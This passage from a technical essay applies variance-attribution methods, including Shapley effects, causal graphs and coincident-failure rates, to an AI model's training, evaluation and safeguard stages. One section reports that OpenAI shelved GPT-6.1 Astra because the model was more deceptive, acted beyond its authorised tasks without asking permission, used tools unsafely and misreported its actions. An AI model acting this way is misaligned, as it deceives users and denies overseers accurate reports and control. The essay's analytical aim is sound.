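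explained(group) = Var(Mean[Y | group]) / Var(Y).

The *Shapley effect* of training is the average, over all orders of the stages, of

explained(training and the stages before it) − explained(the stages before it).

Training's Shapley effect is therefore the average of its ordered components. Training comes before the safeguards in three of the six orders, where it adds 1.96, and after them in the other three, where it adds 0.75. The average, 1.355, is 50% of the variance and equals training's separate 0.75 plus half of the shared 1.21. The safeguards get 40% and evaluation gets 9%. In the compensating case, the shares are 51% for training, 26% for the safeguards and 23% for evaluation. Even at a correlation of −0.9, where the covariance rule gives the safeguards −18%, their Shapley effect is +15%, because learning another stage can't reduce the variance explained.

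Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, list as follows:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if two games are combined into one, each player's shares add up too.

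Additivity is why evaluation gets exactly its own 0.25 here. It is independent of the other stages, so its game is separate from theirs.

These conditions make the rule unique for a given game, but they don't show that explained variance is the right game or justify treating all orders alike if one stage influences another. Shapley described his value as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". Causal versions of the rule use only some of the orders.

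When the stages are independent, a stage's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. For F in the independent case, this gives training 51%, evaluation 14% and the safeguards 35%. These are close to the shares of ln F in the aligned case, although interactions make up 48% of the variance of F in the independent case and none of the variance of ln F in the aligned case. A Shapley effect of about 50% could therefore come from either kind of population. When inputs are correlated, the Shapley effect can also lie outside the range between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur analyse Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, with standard normal inputs and X₁ correlated with X₃. At a correlation of 0.7, their formulas give X₃ a first-order index of 24.5%, a total index of 25.5% and a Shapley effect of 29%.

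### An input that does nothing

The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can assign variance to an input that has no effect on the output. Suppose Y = X₁, where X₁ is the quality of training, and let X₂ be the length of each developer's published safety report. Developers with more harmful models have more problems to describe, so the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.8. Changing the length of a report would not change any failure rate. But length explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance if the analyst learns it first, and none if the analyst learns it second. Its Shapley effect is the average, 32%, which leaves 68% for training.

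The report length doesn't break the null-player condition, because it adds explained variance when the analyst knows nothing else. But it also changes the shares of real stages. Adding it to the independent case of the running example would cut training's share of ln F from 53% to 36% and give the report length 17%, more than evaluation's 13%. Listing h twice under different names would split training's share evenly between the two names. An analyst can therefore make a stage look less important by adding more measurements related to it.

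Defenders reply that the 32% reflects real information. An insurer who can't measure h can learn a lot from the length of the report, and Herin and colleagues accept that credit for correlation can help when deciding which inputs to prioritise. Iooss and Prieur add that a Shapley effect near zero is a safe reason to ignore an input, because it rules out effects through either interaction or correlation. A total index near zero doesn't rule out both, since at a correlation of 0.95 the total indices for training and the safeguards fall to 3% and 2%, while their Shapley effects are 47% and 46%.

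The reply works for predicting failure rates, but it doesn't help identify which stages produce the differences in those rates, since an input that produces none of them may still have a large Shapley effect. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore advise analysts to examine the correlations first and make sure the study includes no such input.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues propose a rule that gives the report length zero. Their *proportional marginal effects* also average the ordered components, but some orders count for more than others. Let remaining(group) be the fraction of variance left, on average, when the analyst knows everything except that group. For one stage this is its total index. If the analyst learns A, then B, then C, the weight of that order is proportional to

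1 / (remaining(C) × remaining(B and C)).

An order gets a large weight if the stages at its end add little. The report length adds nothing when it comes last, so in the limit the orders that put it last get all the weight and its share is zero. Herin and colleagues prove that the share is also zero for any set of inputs the output doesn't depend on, however strongly they correlate with the others, provided that no input is an exact function of the rest.

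The rule divides the variance shared by training and the safeguards in proportion to their separate contributions of 0.75 and 0.48. Training gets 61% of it and the safeguards 39%, whereas Shapley's rule gives each half.

| Rule | Aligned: T / E / D | Compensating: T / E / D | Correlation −0.9: T / E / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance rule | 52% / 9% / 39% | 55% / 23% / 22% | 62% / 56% / −18% |
| Shapley effects | 50% / 9% / 40% | 51% / 23% / 26% | 30% / 56% / 15% |
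| Proportional marginal effects | 55% / 9% / 35% | 47% / 23% / 30% | 27% / 56% / 17% |

Training gets a larger share than under Shapley's rule in the aligned case. It gets a smaller share in the compensating case, because the shared part is negative and more of it is subtracted from the stage with the larger separate contribution. The ratio of training's share to the safeguards' share stays at 61 to 39 whatever their correlation, because the correlation shrinks both separate contributions by the same factor.

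The two rules can rank inputs differently. Herin and colleagues applied both to 2,000 simulated positions of a robot arm, with strong correlations among the lengths of its four segments and among their angles. The longest segment came first under both rules, with 35% of the variance by Shapley effects and 48% by proportional marginal effects. The third segment came fourth by Shapley effects, with 9%, but seventh by proportional marginal effects, with 4%. They regard the sharper ranking from proportional marginal effects as an advantage, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, and they say their tests are too limited to support general claims. They recommend using the two rules together.

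Strong correlation also makes the proportional rule sensitive to estimation errors. At a correlation of 0.95, the rule divides 93% of the variance according to the ratio of two total indices, 2.9% and 1.8%. If errors moved each index by one percentage point in opposite directions, training's share could fall from 57% to 37% or rise to 76%. The same errors would change training's Shapley effect by only half a percentage point.

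### Older versions in regression

Statisticians face the same problem in linear regression when they divide R², the fraction of variance the regression explains, among correlated predictors. A predictor's squared correlation with the output and its squared *semi-partial correlation* (the increase in R² when it enters last) correspond to the first-order and total indices, and have the same drawbacks. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold (1980) averaged the increase in R² over all orders in which the predictors can enter. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that this is Shapley's rule applied to a linear model, so in the running example it gives the same shares of the variance of ln F as the Shapley effects. Feldman's *proportional marginal variance decomposition* (2005) is the regression counterpart of proportional marginal effects.

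*Relative weights* are a shortcut that avoids averaging over orders. The analyst replaces the predictors with the closest set of uncorrelated variables, divides R² among those variables, and then splits each variable's portion among the original predictors in proportion to their squared correlations with it. With two correlated predictors, the result equals the average over orders, so relative weights also give 50%, 9% and 40% in the aligned case. With three or more, the two methods generally differ slightly. Relative weights have the same weakness as Shapley effects and would assign 32% to the report length.

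### Reporting several indices for each stage

Another approach gives each input several indices instead of a single share. Mara and Tarantola (2012) and Kucherenko and colleagues (2012) developed indices that measure an input's contribution with and without the part it shares with other inputs. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) describe the resulting four indices in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*. The *full* indices include the shared part and the *independent* indices exclude it, and each kind has a first-order and a total version.

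Training's full indices come from the rewriting that keeps T and replaces D with D′, and its independent indices from the one that keeps D and replaces T with T′ (the prime marks the part of a stage that the other doesn't predict). The usual definitions then apply. The full first-order index is the ordinary first-order index, and the independent total index is the ordinary total index. The other two are new. For F in the aligned case, the four indices are:

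| Stage | Full first-order | Full total | Independent first-order | Independent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44% | 92% | 8% | 57% |
| Evaluation | 2% | 24% | 2% | 24% |
| Deployment safeguards | 32% | 87% | 4% | 41% |

The full set of indices separates correlation from interaction, which the ordinary pair for training, 44% and 57%, can't do. The rise from 44% to 92% comes from interaction, because both figures include the correlated part, and the fall from 44% to 8% comes from correlation, because both figures exclude interactions. For ln F, training's indices are 73%, 73%, 28% and 28%, which shows correlation without interaction. When the stages are independent, training's indices for F are 31%, 74%, 31% and 74%, which shows interaction without correlation.

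In the earlier example, report length would have full indices of 64% and independent indices of zero. An analyst could see from these that report length predicts the failure rate only through its correlation with training.

But the four indices don't add up to 100%, so they can't show what percentage of the differences comes from training. They are also harder to estimate, because the analyst must rewrite the inputs, which requires knowing how each one is distributed given the others. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the approach difficult to apply in practice.

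### When the output is pass or fail

A regulator may care more about which systems exceed a limit than about the whole range of failure rates. Engineers who study floods or structural collapse have the same interest, so they replace the output with an indicator that equals 1 when the output crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of cases cross it, the variance of the indicator is p(1 − p). The variance that a group of inputs explains is the variance of the conditional probability of crossing, given those inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues apply Shapley's rule to this quantity and call the results *target Shapley effects*.

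Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%, ten times the median. About 8% of systems exceed it in the aligned case. The target Shapley effects are 47% for training, 16% for evaluation and 37% for the safeguards. Evaluation's share is larger than its 9% share of the variance of ln F because a system usually exceeds the limit only when several stages are weak, and a poor evaluation can join weak training and safeguards to push it over. On its own, evaluation explains only 3% of the variance of the indicator. The threshold creates interactions between the stages even though ln F is a plain sum, and Shapley's rule divides each interaction equally among the stages involved.

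Il Idrissi and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified model of a river with six inputs, in which the water rises above a dyke in 0.45% of cases. The river's flow rate accounted for 24% of the variance, its friction coefficient for 23% and the downstream riverbed level for 17%. The other three inputs accounted for about 12% each, which they attribute to interactions. Interactions seem unlikely to explain the 12% for the length of the river stretch, because the length varies by at most 0.2% in either direction, which changes the water's depth by about 0.06%, and it has only a modest correlation with one other input. The 12% is more likely an error in the estimation method, which approximated each conditional distribution from the two nearest points in the sample.

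Existing methods for these effects work for fewer than about ten inputs. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, extend them to larger numbers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of crossing given a group of inputs is p multiplied by a ratio: how common those input values are among failures, divided by how common they are overall. The variance explained by the group is therefore

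p / (1 − p) × (average of the ratio among failures − 1).

If failing systems have the same distribution of safeguards as other systems, the ratio is always 1 and the safeguards explain none of the variance. If failures are concentrated among systems with unusual safeguards, the ratio is large. The formula needs only the distribution of inputs in the whole population and a sample of failures, which engineers already have from estimating p. Monteiro and colleagues use half the failures to estimate how the inputs are distributed among failures and the other half to average the ratio. They repeat this for groups of inputs drawn from random orderings.

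With a fairly simple model of the distributions, a test with 30 correlated inputs, 5,000 failures and 100 random orders took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. A neural-network model took 26 hours and was less accurate for the most important inputs. Monteiro and colleagues also derive error bounds from the same failures, without running the engineering model again, but the bounds are wide. If an input's contribution can vary by up to half the variance depending on the order, 100 orders give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,600 orders.

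More seriously, the bounds don't include bias from poorly estimated distributions. In a forest-fire model with ten inputs, three estimators gave similar results but missed the reference values. Agreement between estimators is therefore weak evidence that a share is right. An analyst of AI systems would also need to know how stage quality is distributed across the whole market, which is much harder to establish than the distributions in an engineering model.

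### The cost of calculation

For ln F in the running example, all of these shares follow from a few variances and one correlation. For a general model, the analyst has to estimate explained variance for many groups of inputs, and the number of orders grows very quickly: 6 for three inputs, but over 3.6 million for ten. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) proposed using all the orders when there are few inputs and a random sample of them otherwise. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque give the number of model runs as

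N_v + m(d − 1) × N_o × N_i,

where d is the number of inputs, m is the number of orders and N_v is the number of runs used to estimate the total variance. For each group, the analyst draws N_o settings of the known inputs and runs the model N_i times at each setting. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 runs for a test function with only three inputs. Proportional marginal effects need no further runs, because they combine the same estimates with different weights.

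*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) presents an algorithm that reduces the computation by several orders of magnitude. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) needs only (d + 1)N runs for N random orders of the d inputs, but when the inputs are correlated it has to draw some of the inputs from their distribution given the others. If the model is slow, analysts can fit a statistical approximation to a few runs and use that instead. Iooss and Prieur found that an approximation based on 200 runs of their test function gave accurate Shapley effects, while those based on 50 or 100 runs were noticeably worse. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque include the approximation's error in their confidence intervals.

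None of the rules that produce a single share per stage can, by that share alone, distinguish interaction from correlation:

| Rule | Sums to 100% | Never negative | Zero for an input without effect | Separates interaction from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered components, one order | Yes | Yes | Only if the input comes after those it correlates with | No |
| Covariance rule, for ln F | Yes | No | Yes | No |
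| Shapley effects | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lindeman–Merenda–Gold and relative weights | Yes, of R² | Yes | No | No, linear models only |
| Proportional marginal effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target Shapley effects | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| First-order and total indices | No | Yes | Total index only | No |
| Full and independent indices, all four | No | Yes | Independent indices only | Yes |

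## Why stages are correlated, and which shares are causal

Suppose an analyst has records of many AI systems and finds a correlation of −0.5 between training and safeguards, as in the compensating case. This could be because developers test each model and put the weaker ones behind stricter filters, or because developers who already have a strict filter rely on it and spend less on safety training, and the analyst can't tell which from the records.

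The shares depend on the causal order of the stages, which is a factual question about how developers behave. If developers respond to test results, training influences the safeguards and comes before them in the order. Training then accounts for 33% of the variance of ln F, evaluation for 23% and the safeguards for 44%. If developers do less training because they trust their filter, the safeguards come first, and the shares are 69% for training, 23% for evaluation and 8% for the safeguards.

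### Causal graphs and causal components

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. If safeguards on one release affect the training of the next, the analyst draws separate variables for each release so that the arrows still run forwards in time.

The notation do(T = t) means setting T to t, regardless of what would normally determine it. This can give a different result from observing that T equals t. In the aligned case, systems whose T is 1 above average have an ln F 1.4 above average, because their safeguards also tend to be worse. If training has no influence on the safeguards, setting T one unit higher would raise ln F by only 1.

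The extra 0.4 comes through a *back-door path*, a route from T to ln F that begins with an arrow pointing into T. For example, a careless developer might produce both a weak model and leaky safeguards. The path then runs from T back to the developer's carelessness, then forward through D to ln F. Comparing only systems with the same safeguards blocks this path.

Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, use such graphs to work out which ordered components are causal. For variables X₁, X₂ and so on, placed in some order before the outcome Y, the component of the j-th variable is

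Mean[Var(Mean[Y | X₁, …, Xⱼ] | X₁, …, Xⱼ₋₁)].

This is the variance that Xⱼ adds once the earlier variables are known. Suppose the order puts causes before their effects. Then the component of Xⱼ is causal if the variables before it block every back-door path from Xⱼ to Y. When they do,

Mean[Y | Xⱼ, earlier variables] = Mean[Y | do(Xⱼ), earlier variables],

so the component measures how much Y varies because Xⱼ varies.

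If the records include every common cause, all the components in a causes-first order meet this condition, because each variable's direct causes come before it and every back-door path passes through one of them. If a common cause is unrecorded, the analyst must check each component against the full graph, including the unmeasured variables. Some components may still be causal when others are not.

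### Patients, hospitals and timely treatment

Saarela and Karvanen illustrate the condition with hospital care. The outcome is whether a patient receives treatment on time, which depends on the patient's social group, clinical condition and hospital. Social group also influences clinical condition, and both influence which hospital the patient attends, so the causes-first order is social group, clinical condition, hospital.

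If nothing else matters, all three components are causal. Now suppose that an unrecorded factor affects both the patient's condition and the timeliness of treatment:

- **Social group:** its component is still causal, because no arrow points into it.
- **Clinical condition:** its component is not causal, because a back-door path runs through the unrecorded factor, and knowing the patient's group doesn't block it.
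- **Hospital:** its component is still causal, because group and condition together block every back-door path.

The hospital component is causal only because the unrecorded factor does not directly affect which hospital patients go to. If it did, the hospital component would not be causal either. Similarly, an unrecorded feature of an AI product's customers might influence both how the developer trains the model and how often the product fails. Training's component would then not be causal, but the safeguards' component would be, provided that the developer chose the safeguards only in response to the model and not to the customers.

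An analyst may also have a reason to put an effect before its cause. For example, someone studying unfair treatment may put clinical condition before social group, to compare groups among patients with the same condition. If there is no unrecorded factor, the group component is still causal, but it measures the effect of group with condition held fixed, which leaves out any effect that group has through condition. The condition component is now only an association, because group influences both condition and outcome and is no longer accounted for first.

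The two questions can have very different answers. Saarela and Karvanen simulated patients from three equally common groups and five hospitals, choosing the numbers so that two effects on the disadvantaged group cancelled. This group was less likely to get timely treatment, other things being equal, but it was also sicker, and sicker patients were more likely to be treated on time. When clinical condition was entered first, group accounted for about 7–8% of the variance. When group was entered first, as in the causes-first order, its component was essentially zero, so an investigator who used only that order would have missed the disparity.

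Estimates can still be wrong when the graph is right. In the simulations, a regression that left out a real interaction between group and hospital underestimated the hospital component. A more flexible machine-learning model, tuned to predict outcomes well, underestimated several components and overestimated the unexplained remainder. Increasing the sample from 500 to 1,500 patients only partly corrected these errors.

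### Safeguards that respond to test results

Developers adjust safeguards to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, as with earlier models in its class. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says OpenAI widened monitoring and tightened filters on its GPT-6.2 models because they had reached a "critical" risk level for cybersecurity and a "high" one for biology and chemistry.

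For harms such as help with hacking, a more capable model can have a higher h, so safeguards that tighten with capability produce a negative correlation between T and D. Neither source shows how large this correlation is, and comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 couldn't measure it, because the two share the same underlying model.

In the compensating case, the response takes the form D = −0.4 T + D′, where D′ is the part of the safeguards that doesn't depend on the model and has a variance of 0.48. So

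ln F = T + E + D = 0.6 T + E + D′.

The response cancels 40% of training's effect on ln F, so training contributes 0.6² × 1.00 = 0.36 of the total variance of 1.09, which is the 33% above. Without the response, training would contribute 1.00.

Training also has a share of 69% if it comes last. By Saarela and Karvanen's reasoning, this share is causal too, but it describes the effect of training with the safeguards held fixed, like the effect of social group among equally sick patients. The safeguards' share of 8% when they come first is not causal, because training influences both the safeguards and ln F.

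The safeguards' 44% includes the effects of test errors. If a test makes a model look safer than it is, the developer chooses a laxer filter, and the error affects D without affecting T. If test errors have half the standard deviation of T, they contribute 0.4² × 0.25 = 0.04 to the variance, or about 4 of the 44 percentage points. E excludes this effect because it measures only how much harm evaluation leaves unfixed. Evaluation can therefore influence failure rates through the safeguards even when its own share is small.

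### Variation passed along a production line

Manufacturers have a similar problem when a part goes through several operations and comes out with the wrong dimensions. Lawless and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of variation transmission in manufacturing processes*, propose following individual parts through the factory, measuring each one after every stage, and using regression to find out where the variation comes from. Fong and Lawless (1998), in *The Analysis of Process Variation Transmission with Multivariate Measurements*, give the basic formula. If a part's measurement after one stage depends on its measurement after the previous stage with slope β, then

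variance after this stage = β² × variance after the previous stage + variance added at this stage.

The first term is the variation passed on from earlier stages. A stage filters out some of this variation if its slope β is below 1 and amplifies it if β is above 1. One of their examples is fitting car hoods. Workers hang the hood, paint the car, install the latch and finally adjust the hood so that it sits flush with the fenders. If the final adjustment fully corrected every earlier error, β would be zero and all the remaining variation would come from the adjustment itself.

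The compensating case works the same way. Leaving evaluation aside, the variance from training is 1.00 before safeguards. Because β is 0.6, a fraction β² = 0.36 of it remains after safeguards, which add 0.48 of their own. If developers compensated fully, training's share of the variance would be zero, even if some models were far more dangerous than others before safeguards were applied.

Fong and Lawless applied the method to 96 pistons, each with four diameters measured after four machining stages. Each stage added roughly 30–60% of the variation present at that point and passed on the rest. They concluded that little of the final variation came from the first two stages and recommended working on the last two. This may understate the contribution of the first two stages. If each diameter depended only on its own earlier value, those stages would account for between 18% and 35% of the final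 variance by their estimates, depending on the diameter. Their full model, however, lets every diameter depend on all four earlier measurements.

Random errors in the earlier measurement make β look smaller than it is, so the analysis attributes some of the earlier stages' variation to later ones. In the compensating case, measuring T with random error half as large as the spread of T lowers the estimated slope from 0.6 to 0.48 and training's apparent share from 33% to 26%. An AI developer using the method would also need to record the same system's harmful-output rate before evaluation, after the fixes and again behind the safeguards.

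### Intrinsic causal contributions

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, develop a related measure from a different starting point. For example, a late train A may delay train B, which then delays train C. C would have been less late if B had arrived on time, but if B added no delay of its own, its *intrinsic contribution* to C's delay is zero.

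To separate the variation that comes from a variable's causes from the variation it adds, they write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything specific to that variable and is independent of the other noise terms. Substituting the equations into each other expresses the outcome entirely in terms of noise. A variable's intrinsic contribution is the variance in the outcome that its noise term explains. This amount can depend on which other noise terms the analyst already knows, so they average it over all orders of the noise terms by Shapley's rule.

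When safeguards respond to test results, the noise terms are T, E and D′. The safeguards' total variance is 0.64, of which 0.16 comes from their response to the model and 0.48 is their own. Because ln F is a sum of the three noise terms, the order in which the analyst learns them doesn't affect their contributions. The intrinsic contributions are 33%, 23% and 44%, the same as the ordered causal components.

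For F itself, the two methods disagree because of interactions:

| Compensating case, safeguards respond to training | Training | Evaluation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln F, either method | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| F, ordered components | 22% | 21% | 57% |
| F, intrinsic contributions | 33% | 23% | 44% |

The ordered components assign each interaction to whichever of its stages comes last, while Shapley's rule divides it equally among them. The table places evaluation before the safeguards. Placing it after them would raise its ordered component of F from 21% to 33%, and the graph doesn't determine which order is right, because neither stage influences the other here. Instead of averaging over orders, Saarela and Karvanen prefer to merge variables that have no causal order and play a similar role, and to report one joint share for them. That is reasonable for a list of clinical measurements,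 but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare evaluation with safeguards.

Intrinsic contributions have their own causal meaning. Janzing and colleagues consider a *structure-preserving intervention*, which leaves the usual response in place and redraws only the noise. Under this intervention, a system would get the safeguards that another developer might have chosen after seeing the same test results. This preserves the overall pattern of models and safeguards across the market, whereas a standard intervention would give a system particular safeguards regardless of its model.

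They admit that this is only one sense of influence. In another example, three authors write a document in turn, each adding a section. Each author's intrinsic contribution is one section, but one might reasonably blame the last author for leaving in mistakes from the other two sections that they could have corrected. Similarly, a team responsible for safeguards didn't produce the weak model, but it could have done more to compensate for the weakness.

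The same data can also fit several sets of equations that imply different contributions. Suppose someone encrypts a text with a random secret key. Without the key, the output is statistically unrelated to the text, just as random noise would be, even though the text contributed to the encrypted output and would have contributed nothing to noise. Janzing and colleagues consider it right that the measure distinguishes these cases, but an analyst couldn't tell them apart from data on the text and the output alone. The analyst has to know, or assume, how the output was produced.

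The result also depends on how far back the graph traces causes. If we leave out the first author, the second appears to have written both sections. The equivalent for AI systems would be leaving out whatever made the training and the safeguards good or bad.

### A developer trait behind both stages

One explanation for the correlation in the aligned case is that some trait of the developer, such as its safety budget or the care it takes, influences both training and safeguards. Write C for this trait, scaled to have a variance of 1, and suppose that C accounts for the whole correlation and is equally correlated with T and D. Each of those correlations must then be √0.5, or about 0.71, since their product is 0.5. So

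T = 0.71 C + T″ and D = 0.57 C + D″,

where T″ and D″ are what remains of each stage once the trait is known. Their variances are 0.50 and 0.32. The trait affects ln F through both stages, with a combined slope of 1.27, and contributes 1.27² = 1.62 of the total variance of 2.69. That is 60%. Training gets 19%, the safeguards 12% and evaluation 9%, so no stage is the main source of the differences between systems.

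The same correlation can also arise without a common trait. A difficult training run might use up money meant for the safeguards, in which case training influences the safeguards. Or leaky safeguards might let harmful conversations into the data for later training, which reverses the arrow. The shares for the aligned case are then:

| Source of the correlation of +0.5 | Developer trait | Training | Evaluation | Safeguards |
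|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training influences the safeguards | – | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Safeguards influence training | – | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| One trait influences both equally | 60% | 19% | 9% | 12% |

The trait can influence one stage more than the other. If its correlation with T is 0.9, its correlation with D has to be 0.56, and the shares become 67% for the trait, 7% for training and 16% for the safeguards. Across all possible splits, the trait's share ranges from 59% to 73%. So an analyst who is confident that a single trait explains the correlation can say that it accounts for most of the variance without knowing how strongly it influences each stage. The division of the rest between training and safeguards is much less certain.

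The trait may be hard to measure. If it is unrecorded, the analyst has only the three stages and must check Saarela and Karvanen's condition for each. When training comes first, its 73% share is not causal, because a back-door path runs from T through the trait to D and on to ln F. The safeguards come last, and their 18% share is causal because holding T fixed blocks the path from D through the trait to T. Evaluation's 9% share is causal because nothing in the graph influences E.

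With no arrow between training and safeguards, the analyst can also put the safeguards first. In that order, training's 28% is causal but the safeguards' 63% is not. Each stage's causal share is therefore the one it gets when it comes last, which is its total index. These shares, including evaluation's, add up to 55%. The remaining 45% is variation that training and the safeguards share, and the analyst can't divide it causally between them using these records. Merging the two stages gives a joint share of 91%, which is causal because the trait affects ln F only through them.

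The safeguards' share is 18% when the trait is unrecorded and 12% when it is recorded. Both figures are causal, but the 18% includes differences in safeguards that come from the trait and can't be predicted from training, so it isn't an intrinsic contribution. The 18% would not be causal if the trait also affected failures by another route. For instance, a careless developer might sell to customers who are more likely to misuse the product, and holding training and evaluation fixed wouldn't block that path.

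Data on several releases from each developer would help distinguish a common trait from a direct influence. If the trait stays the same across releases and is the only source of the correlation, T and D should be unrelated among releases from the same developer. If training influences the safeguards directly, a correlation should remain. This comparison can't show which stage influences the other.

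### When evaluation decides what ships

Even if training and safeguards are independent when developers build their systems, they may be correlated among the systems that reach the public. Suppose each system has independent, standard normal scores for training and safeguards, where higher is worse. The two scores add up to the system's log failure rate, measured from the average, and regulators or developers release only the half of systems with the lower sums.

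A released system with a bad training score must have had a good safeguard score to pass. The two scores are therefore negatively correlated among released systems, with a correlation of −0.47. In the graph, arrows from both stages meet at the decision to release. A path through such a meeting point normally creates no correlation, but it does when we look only at released systems.

Selection reduces the variance of the sum from 2 to 0.73. Before selection, each stage explains 50% of the variance. Afterwards, whichever stage the analyst learns first explains 29% and the other adds 71%. Nobody has adjusted any safeguards, and neither stage has influenced the other, so there is no causal reason to put either stage first. Saarela and Karvanen's condition doesn't support a causal reading here, because release is an effect of both stages, and holding an effect fixed isn't a valid way to block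 a back-door path.

Selection is easily mistaken for a response to test results. In the independent case of the running example, releasing only the half of systems with the lowest failure rates would produce correlations among the released systems of −0.37 between T and D, −0.22 between T and E, and −0.16 between E and D. A negative correlation between every pair of stages is some evidence of selection, though developers who compensate at more than one stage could produce it too. Records of unreleased systems would be better evidence, because if developers respond to weak models with strict safeguards, the correlation should exist among those systems too.

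OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company cancelled a launch planned for October after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done, but it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

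These reasons concern the model's own behaviour, which suggests a different kind of selection from the one above. If a developer rejects weak models whatever safeguards it could put around them, selection creates no correlation. But selecting on training reduces its variance among released systems, which makes training look less important. In the independent case, releasing only the better-trained half of systems would cut the variance of T from 1.00 to 0.36 and training's share from 53% to 29%. The safeguards' share would rise from 34% to 51%, although the safeguards hadn't changed.

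One cancelled launch can't show which kind of selection is more common, and developers may combine selection with a response. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after dropping the earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to establish stronger safeguards. InfoCity instead links the tighter filters to the new model's capabilities. Either way, a dataset of released systems would include GPT-6.2 Astra and its stricter safeguards but not GPT-6.1 Astra. An analyst would need GPT-6.1 Astra's test results to separate selection from response.

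## Stages that miss the same cases

Developer traits, responses to test results and release decisions can make the stages correlated across systems. Coincident failure, where the stages of a single system miss the same cases, can also distort the variance shares.

### Joint miss rates

Suppose two layers of protection face the same harmful cases. The first misses a fraction p₁ of them and the second a fraction p₂. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so the mean of the product is the joint miss rate. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, and a score that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The correlation between two such scores has its own symbol, φ (phi), so

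P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each of two layers misses 10% of cases and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. If the misses were independent, it would be 1%. The first layer passes on 10% of the cases, and the second misses 46% of those. Tested alone, the second layer seems to cut harm tenfold, but behind the first layer it cuts harm by a factor of only 2.2.

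If we swapped the two layers, the 46% would go to the other one, although they are equally good. The formula F = h × m × d also depends on the order of the stages. Because d is a fraction of what remains after evaluation, the formula attributes all of the overlap between evaluation and safeguards to the safeguards.

The joint miss rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two miss rates. If p₁ is the smaller, this limits φ to

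largest φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))),

which equals 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. If evaluation misses half of the harmful outputs and a filter misses 10%, the ceiling is 0.33. At that value, evaluation has also missed everything the filter misses, and d is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The filter described earlier, which misses 15% of what evaluation missed and 5% of what it caught, has a φ of 0.17. That looks weak but is half of the maximum.

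A small φ also raises the second layer's miss rate more when the first layer misses few cases. If the first layer misses 1% of cases and the second misses 10%, a φ of 0.1 means the second layer misses 40% of the cases that reach it, rather than 10%. If the first layer misses half of all cases, the same φ raises that share only to 13%.

Overlap between stages affects attribution only if it differs between systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the rate at which a checker misses the flaws that actually reach it, divided by the rate at which it misses flaws planted independently. In the example of two 10% layers, the ratio is 4.6. If it were 4.6 in every system, it would add the same 1.53 to every ln F, so shares based on separate tests would still be correct, although the failure rates would be wrong. Suppose instead that half of all developers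 use one model for both evaluation and filtering, with a ratio of 4.6, while the other half use unrelated models, with a ratio of 1. The logarithm of the ratio then has a variance of 0.58, nearly as much as the whole variance of D in the running example, and none of it would show up in separate tests of the two stages.

### Shared difficulty

Layers with no parts in common can still miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this for computer programs. Let u(x) be the probability that the first layer misses case x, and v(x) the probability that the second does. Suppose that, for any given case, a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Both layers then miss case x with probability u(x) × v(x), and averaging over cases gives

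P(both miss) = Mean[u × v] = p₁p₂ + Cov(u, v).

The rate at which both layers miss exceeds the rate expected under independence by the covariance of their miss probabilities, u and v, across cases. If the same kind of process produced both layers, u and v are the same function and the covariance is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every case is equally hard.

Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each of two layers misses 67% of the hard cases and 3.7% of the easy ones. Each layer would miss 10% of all cases, and φ is 0.4, as before. The first layer catches nearly all the easy cases, so two-thirds of the cases that reach the second layer are hard. The second layer therefore misses 46% of the cases that reach it.

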